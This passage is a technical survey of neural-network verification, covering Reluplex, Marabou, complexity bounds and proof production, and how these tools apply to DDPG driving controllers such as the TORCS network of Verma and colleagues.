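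Depth can also produce many regions from few units. Two ReLU units can compute the function 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1. Feeding the result into another such pair doubles the number of rises and falls. After ten layers, the network has 20 units and 1,024 straight pieces, whereas 20 units in a single layer with one input can produce at most 21.

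### When verification takes polynomial time

The 3-SAT proof needs one input per variable, so harder formulas require networks with more inputs. The proof does not show how the difficulty of verification changes when the number of inputs stays fixed and only the number of units grows. Ferlez and Shoukry answered this question for two kinds of network.

A network with a single hidden layer can be verified in time polynomial in the number of units n, if the number of inputs d is fixed. One algorithm moves through the regions of the input space without trying combinations of active and inactive units that no input can produce. The network is linear within each region, so the algorithm solves one linear program there for each limit on the output. The property holds if the output stays within its limits in every region.

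However, the exponent in that polynomial grows with the number of inputs, d. The bound on running time includes the factor nᵈ⁺², as well as the time needed to solve each linear program. Doubling the number of units multiplies this factor by 16 with two inputs and by about two billion with 29, so a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to be useful for the car.

The other kind is the two-level lattice network. It computes several linear functions of the input, takes the smallest value within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these. The ranking of the linear functions determines which one gives the output, and this ranking changes only at the hyperplanes where two of them are equal. With 64 linear functions, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 such hyperplanes, which cut a two-dimensional input space into at most about two million regions. Ferlez and Shoukry tested their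 program on randomly generated lattice networks with two inputs and 8 to 64 linear functions, and the time needed to go through the regions grew polynomially.

Choosing a lattice network doesn't necessarily make a controller easier to verify. A lattice network has to contain every linear function that appears in its output. For some deep networks, the number of these functions is exponential in the number of units, so the equivalent lattice network would be exponentially larger. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that their result relates verification time to the size of the network, not to how complicated a function it can represent.

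DDPG actors are usually neither shallow nor lattices. For ordinary networks with d inputs and h hidden layers of up to n units, Froese and colleagues give a running time in which the exponent of n grows with h × d, so it is polynomial in n if h and d are fixed. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the standard but unproven assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Even with one hidden layer, the number of inputs has to stay in the exponent. If the depth can grow without limit, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

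### The price of each pivot

More units also make each step of Reluplex slower. Each pivot rewrites the tableau, and if the tableau is dense, meaning few of its coefficients are zero, the solver has to recalculate nearly all of them. A dense tableau with six times as many rows and columns has 36 times as many coefficients, so a pivot takes about 36 times as long.

The encoding has one row for each ReLU unit and each output. It has one column for each input and each output, plus two for each ReLU unit. An aircraft network with 300 units, five inputs and five outputs therefore has 305 rows and 610 columns, or about 186,000 coefficients. A network with 1,800 units, 29 inputs and two outputs has 1,802 rows and 3,631 columns, or about 6.5 million coefficients, which is 35 times as many.

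A solver that skips zero coefficients can do less work than this, because each unit's row initially involves only the layer before it. Most coefficients therefore start at zero, although substitutions gradually make more of them non-zero. But the number of non-zero coefficients also grows quickly with network size. If the aircraft network's units are spread evenly over its six layers, it has 13,000 weights, while a network with three layers of 600 units has about 739,000, or 57 times as many.

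Slower pivots add little work compared with case splits. Five additional unstable units can multiply the number of cases by 32, almost as much as the entire increase in the time a dense pivot takes. Slower pivots could turn an hour of work into a day and a half, but only the number of cases can make a query impossible to finish.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

Verification time can vary greatly between queries about the same network. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to one input point could change the advice given by an aircraft network. When each coordinate could vary by up to 0.01, Reluplex proved in 6 seconds that the advice would not change. When each could vary by up to 0.1, the proof took 14,560 seconds, about 2,400 times as long. The network and the size of the tableau were identical, so the likeliest explanation is that the larger region lets more units switch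 between active and inactive.

A network can also be made easy to verify without changing its size. Increasing every bias far enough makes all the units active throughout the region, which reduces the query to one linear problem, though the network would no longer drive the car. Marzari and colleagues describe the worst-case running time of SAT-based verification as exponential in the number of non-linearities. Within a given region, stable units are linear, so only the unstable ones count toward this number. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded, however many purely linear units the network has. A verifier can replace every stable unit with a linear one, so bounding the number of unstable units is enough for polynomial time.

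The number of unstable units in the query's region therefore predicts the query's difficulty better than the number of parameters or the total number of ReLU units. It is still an imperfect predictor, because the count depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are and some unstable units barely affect the output. If the bounds already show that the pedal stays below 0.5, the verifier can rule out a value of 0.8 without splitting on any unit. A larger region can even make a query easier if it includes a counterexample. At another input, Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.025 were harmless, but only 24 seconds to find a harmful change when the limit was 0.05.

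Larger networks are usually harder to verify because they tend to have more unstable ReLU units. Tighter bounds, or training that keeps more units stable, can reduce the number of unstable units without removing any parameters.

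## The network sizes that Reluplex and Marabou have handled

Before Reluplex, tools built specifically for neural networks could verify a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues cite work from 2010 and 2012 on networks of sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth curve. The method in that work replaced each curve with straight pieces and passed the result to a general-purpose SMT solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, the method refined the pieces and tried again. Two approaches from 2016 gave weaker guarantees. One covered only input regions so small that no ReLU unit changed state, and the other checked a finite set of points and assumed that the property also held between them.

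### The aircraft networks

Reluplex's main test was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. They worried that this was too large for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing the table with neural networks. The system uses seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advice. The developers restricted the last two to a fixed set of values and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

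This design also makes verification easier, because it leaves each 300-unit network with only five inputs. Each of the five outputs scores one possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on two of these networks, chosen arbitrarily. Each of the eight queries tested whether one output could reach a given value. The table also includes Reluplex's results under the same four-hour limit.

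| Solver | Queries answered | Time per answered query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on all three queries that Gurobi answered, so Reluplex's advantage was on the queries that required splitting. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison does not show how the solvers would perform on unsatisfiable ones.

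### Ten properties

The harder test was a set of ten properties, most of which required an UNSAT proof. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. Properties 3 and 4 concern an intruder directly ahead, and properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time (seconds) | Average per network | Total splits |
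|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | UNSAT | 394,517 | 2.7 hours | 1,522,384 |
| 1 | 4 | Timeout | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | UNSAT | 463 | 8 minutes | 88,388 |
| 2 | 35 | SAT | 82,419 | 39 minutes | 284,515 |
| 3 | 42 | UNSAT | 28,156 | 11 minutes | 52,080 |
| 4 | 42 | UNSAT | 12,475 | 5 minutes | 23,940 |
| 5 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,355 | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| 6 | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 50 hours | 548,496 |
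| 7 | 1 | Timeout | – | – | – |
| 8 | 1 | SAT | 40,102 | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| 9 | 1 | UNSAT | 99,634 | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| 10 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,944 | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

Reluplex answered 166 of the 171 queries in about ten days of computing time. All the networks have the same architecture, yet property 6 took about 600 times as long to check as property 4 took per network on average. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on property 7 to its large input region and to the particular network.

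The number of splits was tiny compared with the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. For property 1, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network, roughly as many as an exhaustive search over 15 units would need. Some branches went deeper than 15 splits, with an average maximum of 47 nested splits, but most ended early. The nesting was deepest on property 8, where it reached 69.

Reluplex often had to split on 10 per cent of the units in an aircraft network, or 30 of 300, before the bounds settled the rest. If the same fraction applied to a network with 1,800 units, Reluplex would have to split on 180, and the number of possible combinations would rise from about a billion to about 10⁵⁴. There is no evidence that the fraction stays constant as networks grow, but the calculation shows why success with 300 units is a poor guide to success with 1,800.

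### Larger regions and two copies

Katz and colleagues tested small input changes at five arbitrary points of one network. The table compares points 3 and 5, where every answer was UNSAT. At point 5, the proof time rose from 6 to 14,560 seconds. The radius is the most that each coordinate could change.

| Radius | Point 3 (seconds) | Point 5 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 53 | 221 |
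| 0.05 | 99 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 436 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 863 | 14,560 |

At the largest radius, the proof for point 5 took 17 times as long as the proof for point 3, although the network and region size were the same. Repeated queries like these can also locate the largest safe radius, which Katz and colleagues placed between 0.025 and 0.05 for point 4.

Proving that a network is robust at one point does not establish that it is robust at others. Robustness at all points, known as global robustness, is checked with a query that contains two copies of the network. For an aircraft network, this query would have 600 ReLU units and ten inputs. Katz and colleagues proved global robustness only for small networks.

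### Marabou

Reluplex was a prototype built around GLPK, an open-source linear-programming solver, and moving queries and results between the two programs slowed it down. Its successor, Marabou, appeared in 2019 with its own simplex solver. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex. Marabou kept Reluplex's strategy of repairing violated relations before splitting.

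Marabou also uses the network's layered structure. Reluplex tightened bounds one equation at a time, whereas Marabou can express the bounds on a hidden unit as weighted sums of the network's inputs. This preserves some of the relationships between units that bounding each unit separately would lose.

Marabou also added a divide-and-conquer mode, which splits the input region instead of the states of ReLU units. In the 2019 tests, Marabou gave each query five seconds. If the query timed out, it divided the region into four parts and gave each part 1.5 times as long, repeating this until it had settled every part or found a counterexample. Ten rounds of division could produce about a million parts, each with a limit of 288 seconds. Smaller regions tend to have fewer unstable units, so solving all the parts can take less time than solving the original query, even on one processor. The parts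 can also run in parallel on several processors. On 64 processor cores, Marabou answered all 180 of its aircraft test queries within two hours each.

Dividing the input region works best when there are few inputs. Cutting every input's range in half produces 32 parts for five inputs but about 537 million for 29. A solver can instead divide just some of the ranges, but this narrows the bounds less. By default, Marabou 2.0 divides the input region only for networks with ten inputs or fewer, so it would do this for an aircraft network but split on ReLU units for the car network, which has 29 inputs.

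### What changed in Marabou 2.0

Marabou 2.0 uses DeepSoI by default in place of the Reluplex procedure. Reluplex repairs one ReLU relation at a time, while DeepSoI adds up how far the current values are from satisfying all the relations and tries to bring the total to 0. DeepSoI makes some of its choices at random, and when it has to split, it picks the unit with the largest estimated effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex in tests.

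DeepSoI also works with a relaxation of the ReLU relations, a set of linear limits that every true solution obeys. The two-unit network from the Reluplex paper shows how such limits can help. When the input x lies between −1 and 1, each unit's sum also lies between −1 and 1. The graph of max(0, b) over that range never rises above the straight line from 0 at b = −1 to 1 at b = 1, so

f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2.

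Adding the two gives f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1. A linear solver with these limits can rule out an output of 1.5 without the split that Reluplex needed.

Splits also require less computation in Marabou 2.0, which introduces a nonnegative variable a = f − b for each unit. The solver makes a unit active by requiring b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, or inactive by requiring b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0. Both cases change only bounds, so the solver never has to add an equation or save a copy of the tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this change more than halved the running time of the simplex solver.

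Marabou 2.0 was compared with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, with one processor core and one hour allowed for each query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version. On one query about a robot's navigation controller, the time for an UNSAT proof fell from 3,478 to 171 seconds. The new version also finished five proofs in 6 to 14 minutes that the old one could not finish in an hour. But on another robot query, the old version found a counterexample in 0.2 seconds, while the new one took 25.5 seconds.

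Size remained a problem despite these gains. Marabou came second in the field's 2023 competition with 594 solved queries, behind a GPU-based verifier with 721, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is wider on large networks. Lists of competition entries can mislead, because taking part in a benchmark does not mean solving its queries. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), Marabou took part in a benchmark named after VGG-16, an image classifier far larger than any aircraft network. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the same version appears in two more image benchmarks, cifar100 and tinyimagenet.

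### Replacing the network with a smaller one

Another way to verify a large network is to verify a smaller one in its place. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher and colleagues (2019) build the smaller network so that any property proved for it also holds for the original.

Suppose that two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that a network's output is

max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + 3x₂ − 1).

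Taking the larger weight for each input gives a single unit that is never below either of the original two, and counting it twice gives

2 max(0, 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1).

This output is never lower than the original network's, and its maximum is 8. A verifier that proves this output cannot reach 9 therefore proves the same for the original network, while handling one ReLU unit instead of two.

The smaller network is less precise. The original output never exceeds 5, but if the query is whether it can reach 6, the smaller network gives a false alarm at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Running the original network on that input exposes the error. The verifier then has to undo some of the merging and try again on a larger network. Abstraction therefore saves work when a property holds by a wide margin, because a coarse approximation is enough. When the margin is narrow, the verifier may have to restore most of the original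 network after several failed attempts.

### What proofs cost

Another weakness of Reluplex is that a rounding error can lead to a false UNSAT answer. To address this, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proofs to Marabou that another program can check. Each proof is a tree that branches at every split. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers, one for each equation in the tableau, that combine the equations into an obvious contradiction.

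In the two-unit example, Reluplex refuted an output of at least 1.5 by splitting on the first unit. If that unit is active, the equations y − f₁ − f₂ = 0, f₁ − b₁ = 0 and b₁ − x = 0 add up to

y − f₂ − x = 0.

But y is at least 1.5, f₂ is 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5. The checker only needs to add the equations and compare the bounds, without repeating the search that found them. The inactive case leads to a similar contradiction.

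Producing proofs added an average of 5.7 per cent to the running time on the aircraft networks. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou produced proofs for 113 of the 180 queries. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99 per cent of the more than 1.46 million branch ends in these proofs, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest. Proof production did not yet work with parallel solving in version 2.0.

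Memory is a bigger problem than time. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a proof can require a lot of memory even for a small network, because its size depends heavily on the number of splits. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues measured this on the aircraft networks in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), with 16 GB of memory and five hours per query. Standard proof production answered 123 of the 180 queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. The average proof had about 302,000 lists of multipliers. With about 600 equations in the tableau, storing every multiplier as an eight-byte number would take about 1.5 GB per proof.

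Many of those lists justify bounds that Marabou derived but never needed for the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues traced which bounds each contradiction depends on and deleted the rest. This shortened the average proof by 80 per cent and increased the running time by 13 per cent. With this change, Marabou solved 151 queries and no longer ran out of memory, but 29 queries timed out.

The same study includes a network close in size to the driving controller. It has seven layers of 250 ReLU units, or 1,750 in total, and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images. The queries tested whether small changes to an image could make the network misclassify it as a specific wrong digit. Every version of the tool proved the same 104 of the 189 queries UNSAT. Standard proof production took 21 minutes on average for these, and checking the proofs took another 27 minutes.

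A smaller network can be harder to verify. In a benchmark of 12 networks with 65 to 198 ReLU units, used as safety certificates for control systems, every version ran out of memory on the same query. These runs had only 2 GB of memory, but the network in that query had less than an eighth as many units as the image classifier.

### Conv-Reluplex

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the original Reluplex to convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filter at every position. The paper does not mention Marabou, and its newest dated reference is from 2018, so it is better evidence of what the 2017 method can be adapted to do than of the state of verification in 2026.

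Their network also classifies MNIST digits, and they report that it has more than 4,000 ReLU units. Reluplex searches over only some of these. The convolutional layers first turn an image into numerical features, and Reluplex then examines only the fully connected layers that follow, with these features as inputs. For one image of a 6, it found no misclassification when each feature could change by up to 0.2, but at 0.3 it found features that the network classified as a 5.

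Xu and colleagues then work backwards through the earlier layers to find an image that would produce the altered features, and discard the counterexample if they can't. The UNSAT result has a more serious limitation, because it covers a range of features and does not establish a safe range for the image without a calculation of how far the features can move when the pixels change. Xu and colleagues give no solving times, and they say their method can handle only smaller networks.

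### Limits and largest sizes

In the table below, "limit" means the tool failed on at least some queries at that size, and "largest tried" means only that the study tested nothing larger.

| Tool and year | Architecture | ReLU units | Inputs | Time | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017 (property 1) | 6 layers of 50 | 300 | 5 | 2.7 hours per proof | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | Limit |
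| Reluplex, 2017 (property 7) | 6 layers of 50 | 300 | 5 | Timeout | Open | Limit |
| Marabou, 2019 (64 cores) | 6 layers of 50 | 300 | 5 | Under 2 hours per query | Answered all 180 queries | No limit reached |
| Marabou with full proofs, 2025 | 6 layers of 50 | 300 | 5 | Up to 5 hours per query | Answered 123 of 180, ran out of memory on 57 | Limit |
| Marabou with shortened proofs, 2025 | 6 layers of 50 | 300 | 5 | Up to 5 hours per query | Answered 151 of 180, timed out on 29 | Limit |
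| Marabou with full proofs, 2025 | 7 layers of 250 | 1,750 | 784 | 21 minutes per proof | Proved at least 104 of 189 | Largest tried |
| Conv-Reluplex, 2026 | Convolutional | Over 4,000, only some of them in the verified part | Image features | Not given | One image safe at 0.2, unsafe at 0.3 | Largest tried |

The 1,750-unit result may be close to a limit for Marabou with proofs, because Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark to which that version "reasonably scales". The result is consistent with the failures at 300 units because the image queries allow only small changes around one picture, while the aircraft properties cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds. A rule for the edge of the track is more like the aircraft properties, since it has to hold for every speed and road shape that the designer includes.

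## How large DDPG actors are, and the claim that they cannot be verified

The original DDPG actor, from Lillicrap and colleagues, had 700 ReLU units in two hidden layers of 400 and 300, followed by a tanh output. That is well under half the number of units in the driving network that Verma and colleagues considered too large to verify. The DDPG actor had about 130,000 parameters, of which 120,000 (400 × 300) were the weights between the two hidden layers.

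Their actor also used batch normalization, which shifts and rescales the values in each layer so that they have a similar spread. The shift and scale depend on the current batch of examples during training but stay fixed afterwards. Normalization is then a linear step that a verifier can merge into the neighbouring weights and biases, so it adds no ReLU units or case splits.

Lillicrap and colleagues used the same two hidden layers for more than 20 tasks to show that one set-up could learn all of them without adjustment. The simplest tasks have three inputs and one action. One of the hardest, in which a robot arm has to grab a block and lift it, has 102 inputs and nine actions. In some training runs, the same architecture also learned to drive well enough to complete a lap in TORCS, but in others it never learned to drive sensibly. The best of five runs scored 1,840, while the average was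 −393.

A second version of the actor took as input three successive colour frames of 64 × 64 pixels, or 36,864 numbers. The frames passed through three convolutional layers with 32 filters each, then two fully connected layers of 200 units. This network has about 430,000 parameters, only 3.3 times as many as the other version. The difference in ReLU units is much larger, because a convolutional layer reuses each filter's weights at every position in the image but has a separate unit for each position. If the first layer's filters moved four pixels at a time, that layer alone would have about 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 units.

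Image inputs also make it harder to specify what the verifier should prove. For a sensor reading, "at the edge of the track" is a range from 0.9 to 1, but no list of ranges for individual pixels describes every image that a car's camera could capture there.

### Why actors have the sizes they do

Nothing in the DDPG algorithm determines the size of the actor. To improve the actor μ, the algorithm changes its weights θ in the direction

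average over stored observations s of ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇_θ μ(s), with a = μ(s).

The first factor is how fast the critic's estimate Q changes with the action, and the second is how fast the action changes with the weights. DDPG can use any network for which a computer can calculate these rates, whatever its width or depth, so designers choose a size by habit, by experiment or to fit their hardware.

Many designers give their actors layers of 400 and 300 units out of habit. CleanRL is a widely used library of reinforcement-learning code, and its documentation, *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG)*, gives an actor with these layers and a tanh output. Anyone who starts from that code inherits the sizes. But the blogger yanpanlau (2016), in *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras*, trained a network with layers of 300 and 600 units to drive in TORCS. The actor that moves a robot's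 gripper in *Robotic Control of the Deformation of Soft Linear Objects* (2023) has three layers of 256 units.

Some actors are much smaller. Packt's *DDPG training and results* describes a robot whose hardware could not run a large network, so the designer cut the actor to one hidden layer of 20 units. The resulting actor has 28 inputs, four outputs and 640 weights. If the hidden units are ReLUs, even the naive encoding would have only about a million combinations to check.

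| Controller | Hidden layers | Hidden units | Compared with an aircraft network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with limited hardware | 20 | 20 | 0.07 times |
| Original DDPG actor, 2015 | 400, 300 | 700 | 2.3 times |
| Soft-object gripper, 2023 | 256, 256, 256 | 768 | 2.6 times |
| Public TORCS code, 2016 | 300, 600 | 900 | 3 times |
| Network described by Verma and colleagues, 2018 | 600, 600, 600 and smaller layers | At least 1,800 | At least 6 times |

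Reducing the size does not always hurt performance. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) compares a DDPG set-up with two hidden layers of ReLU units to one with a single layer of 400 GELU units, and finds similar performance over six training runs. The two set-ups differ in activation function as well as depth. Reluplex cannot verify the smaller network because it requires piecewise-linear activation functions, and GELU, though it resembles ReLU, is a smooth curve.

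Other popular algorithms for continuous control have defaults of a similar size. TD3, a refinement of DDPG, started out with the same 400 and 300 units. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, commonly uses two layers of 256 ReLU units. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, often uses two layers of only 64 tanh units. Such a PPO actor has fewer than half as many hidden units as an aircraft network, but Reluplex cannot handle it unmodified because of the tanh units. Robotics researchers now build controllers from vision-language models with billions of parameters, so a racing network with 1,800 units is small by the standards of 2026.

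### The claim of 2018

Verma and colleagues wrote that, "so far as we know", the best verifiers then available could not handle their network in a reasonable amount of time because of its size and complexity. They did not claim to have shown that it was beyond verification. As an example, they said that Reluplex had been tested on networks "at most 300 nodes wide", whereas theirs had three layers of 600 nodes and some smaller layers.

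The figure of 300 is wrong as a width. Katz and colleagues give it as the total number of ReLU units in an aircraft network, which has six hidden layers of 50. The racing network was 12 times as wide as anything Reluplex had handled and had at least six times as many ReLU units. Comparing the stated widths suggests it was only twice the size, so the mistake made the argument look weaker than it was.

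Verma and colleagues do not report running Reluplex or any other verifier on the network. Their claim that it cannot be verified is a prediction based on its size, and they do not say which property they had in mind. The prediction was reasonable for a property that covers wide ranges of speeds and road shapes, since Reluplex had already timed out on networks with 300 units. Size alone would not justify the same prediction for a property that covers only small changes around a single set of readings.

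### Which network had three layers of 600?

The three layers of 600 also may not have belonged to the actor. Verma and colleagues describe the network as "used to implement the DDPG algorithm", but DDPG trains both an actor and a critic, and a verifier can ignore the critic.

The code that accompanies yanpanlau's blog post, *DDPG Keras Torcs*, closely fits their description if one counts the critic's layers. The critic has one layer of 300 units and three of 600, while the actor has only two layers, one of 300 units and one of 600. Both networks receive 29 sensor readings: the car's angle to the track, 19 range finders, track position, three speeds, four wheel speeds and the engine speed. Verma and colleagues also used 29 sensors, and both projects trained on a track called Aalborg.

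This evidence is circumstantial because Verma and colleagues do not say that they used the public code, which outputs three actions (steering, acceleration and brake), while their controller had only steering and acceleration. If they did use it, their actor may have had 900 ReLU units, three times as many as an aircraft network rather than six times, though its widest layer would still have had 600.

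Only 900 of the 2,100 hidden units in the public code's critic could need a case split, so counting units can mislead here too. Two of the critic's 600-unit layers, one for the sensor features and one for the action, are linear. A verifier could merge them into the ReLU layer that combines their outputs.

### Actions that are numbers

An aircraft network scores five pieces of advice and the lowest score wins, whereas a DDPG actor outputs numbers that go straight to the controls. This makes some queries easier to write for the actor. Checking whether the aircraft network can advise "clear of conflict" takes four linear inequalities, because that score must be no higher than any of the other four. Checking whether it can advise anything other than "strong right" takes an "or", because any of the other four scores could be the lowest. Checking whether the actor's pedal output can reach 0.8 takes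 a single inequality.

The designer has to choose the threshold, though, because there is no natural boundary between gentle and hard acceleration, whereas a ranking changes at a definite point. If the limit is 0.8, a controller that sets the pedal to 0.799 at the edge of the track passes. A threshold just above the network's highest pedal value also makes the proof take longer, since it requires tighter bounds and usually more splits.

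The threshold for hard acceleration has some practical relevance in TORCS. Lillicrap and colleagues rewarded the car's speed along the track and penalised collisions. yanpanlau found training unstable with a reward for speed along the track, and suspected that the network was learning to press the accelerator very hard, hit the edge of the track and end the run early. He got better results by also penalising sideways speed and distance from the centre.

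### Removing the tanh

Reluplex cannot represent the curve of tanh, but because tanh always increases, it can check a limit on one action by checking the matching limit on z, the value that enters the tanh. If the pedal value is (1 + tanh z)/2, it is at least 0.8 exactly when tanh z ≥ 0.6, which means z ≥ ln 2 ≈ 0.693147. The public TORCS code instead uses the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the pedal. The sigmoid also always increases, so the condition becomes z ≥ ln 4, or about 1.386.

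The verifier has to round ln 2 because it has infinitely many decimal places. Rounding down to 0.693 makes the query slightly too broad, so an UNSAT answer still proves the original property. A SAT answer may be a false alarm with a pedal value just under 0.8, but running the full network on the counterexample would reveal this.

The same method works for separate limits on several actions, such as a pedal value of at least 0.8 and a steering value of at least 0.5. It fails when a property adds or subtracts actions. For example, a rule that steering plus pedal must not exceed 1.2 limits the sum of two tanh values, and no linear condition on the values before the tanh is equivalent to that limit. Closed-loop properties have a similar problem because the car's motion depends on the actual pedal value, not just on whether it passes a threshold.

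### Smoothness

A designer might also want small changes in the readings never to cause a large change in steering. For one fixed set of readings, this is an ordinary query because the network's steering at that point is a known number. Proving it for all readings at once is a form of global robustness, and the query needs two copies of the actor. For example, the verifier might check whether two sets of readings that differ by at most 0.01 in each sensor can produce steering values more than 0.2 apart. One inequality on the steering difference is enough, because swapping the two copies covers a difference in the other direction.

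This query has at least 3,600 ReLU units and 58 inputs for an actor with three layers of 600 units. It has 1,400 ReLU units for the original DDPG actor, compared with 600 for an aircraft network.

The tanh is harder to remove here because the query subtracts one steering value from another. But the slope of tanh is never more than 1, so if the two values before the tanh differ by at most 0.2, the steering values also differ by at most 0.2. A verifier can therefore check the difference before the tanh instead. Any proof it finds this way is sound, but it can raise false alarms when the steering is close to its limit. For example, values of 3 and 5 before the tanh differ by 2, but they give almost the same steering values, 0.995 and 0.9999.

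The racing network would probably have failed such a test. Verma and colleagues measured how widely its steering varied over a race, and on Aalborg the standard deviation was 0.90, close to the maximum of 1 for values between −1 and 1. The steering was therefore beyond half of its maximum, to the left or the right, in about three quarters of the steps or more. Standard deviation measures the spread of values, not the change from one step to the next, so this does not prove that the steering was jerky. But Verma and colleagues describe it as very irregular. If it was, a smoothness query would most likely be SAT, and a verifier, or even a search by sampling, might find a counterexample without much difficulty.

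### A short program that imitates the network

Verma and colleagues replaced the network with a program that a person can read, rather than verifying the network itself. Their method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), starts from the trained network and a template that restricts the program's form. For TORCS, the template allows "if" statements that choose between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard formula that adds the distance from a target value, the sum of recent distances, and the latest change.

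The search works in a loop:

1. The network drives a lap, and the method records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. The method looks for a program whose actions on those readings are as close as possible to the network's. It tries different structures, starting with short ones, and tunes the numbers in each.
3. The best program drives a lap of its own. This may take it into situations that the network never got into, such as heading for a wall.
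4. The method records what the network would have done in those situations, adds this to the data and returns to step 2. It stops when the program's reward no longer improves.

The resulting program for the pedal uses only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and track position. If r₀ is the latest engine speed and r₁ the one before it, the program computes

3.97 (T − r₀) + 0.01 × (sum of T − r over the last five readings) + 48.79 (r₁ − r₀).

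The target T is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise.

### What they proved about the program

This program is linear apart from the choice of T, so a proof involves very few cases. Verma and colleagues proved that if the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the pedal value changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. One can check this by hand, since the readings contribute at most about (3.97 + 48.79) × 0.006 ≈ 0.32 and a switch between the two targets adds about 0.16, for a total of about 0.48.

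They state a similar result for steering, that if track position changes by less than 0.006 in total, steering changes by less than 0.11. This bound does not hold for the steering programs printed in their appendix. The one trained on Aalborg multiplies the latest change in track position by 49.98 and has two smaller terms with coefficients of 0.97 and 0.05, which brings the sum of the coefficients to 51. If the car has been steady on the centre line and the next reading is 0.005, the steering value jumps by 51 × 0.005 = 0.255. A limit of 0.31 would be correct, so 0.11 may be a misprint.

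Verma and colleagues also proved limits that hold for all engine speeds between 0 and 1 and all track positions between −1 and 1. The steering value stays within 101.08 of zero, and the pedal value stays between −54.53 and 53.03. They acknowledge that these limits are of little use in the TORCS simulator, which cuts off any value outside the permitted range.

None of these properties implies that the car drives safely. The program breaks the rule against hard acceleration at the edge of the track, where T is 0.40. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.1, the formula gives 3.97 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1.5 ≈ 1.21, which the simulator reduces to full throttle. Finding out whether the car ever reaches the edge at such a low engine speed requires closed-loop analysis. Still, this counterexample took one line of arithmetic to find, which is an advantage of the program over a network with 1,800 ReLU units.

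### What the program costs

The program is slower than the network, especially on the harder track. Verma and colleagues give the average lap time over a three-lap race:

| Track | Network | Program | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 54.27 seconds | 1:01.56 | 13 per cent |
| Aalborg | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 | 45 per cent |

More complicated programs might close some of the gap, but the "if" statements helped little in these tests. Without them, the lap times were 1:01.60 and 2:45.13. The network mattered much more. When the search had no network to imitate, it produced a program that took 2:07.09 on the easier track, and on Aalborg it found no program within the 12-hour limit that could finish the race.

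The program did better than the network in unfamiliar conditions. On four tracks not used to train either, the network crashed every time, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the program finished every race. Verma and colleagues also simulated faults in the engine-speed and track-position sensors, the only two the pedal program uses. When they blocked readings with 50 per cent probability on CG-Speedway-1, the network crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976.

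A designer who can accept the slower laps may therefore prefer the program for reasons other than verification. But proofs about the program do not carry over to the network. NDPS keeps their actions close only on the readings it has recorded and does not limit how much they can differ elsewhere. Transferring a proof would require showing that the network's actions stay within some distance of the program's across the whole region, which is itself a query about the network.

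## How bound propagation raised the size limit

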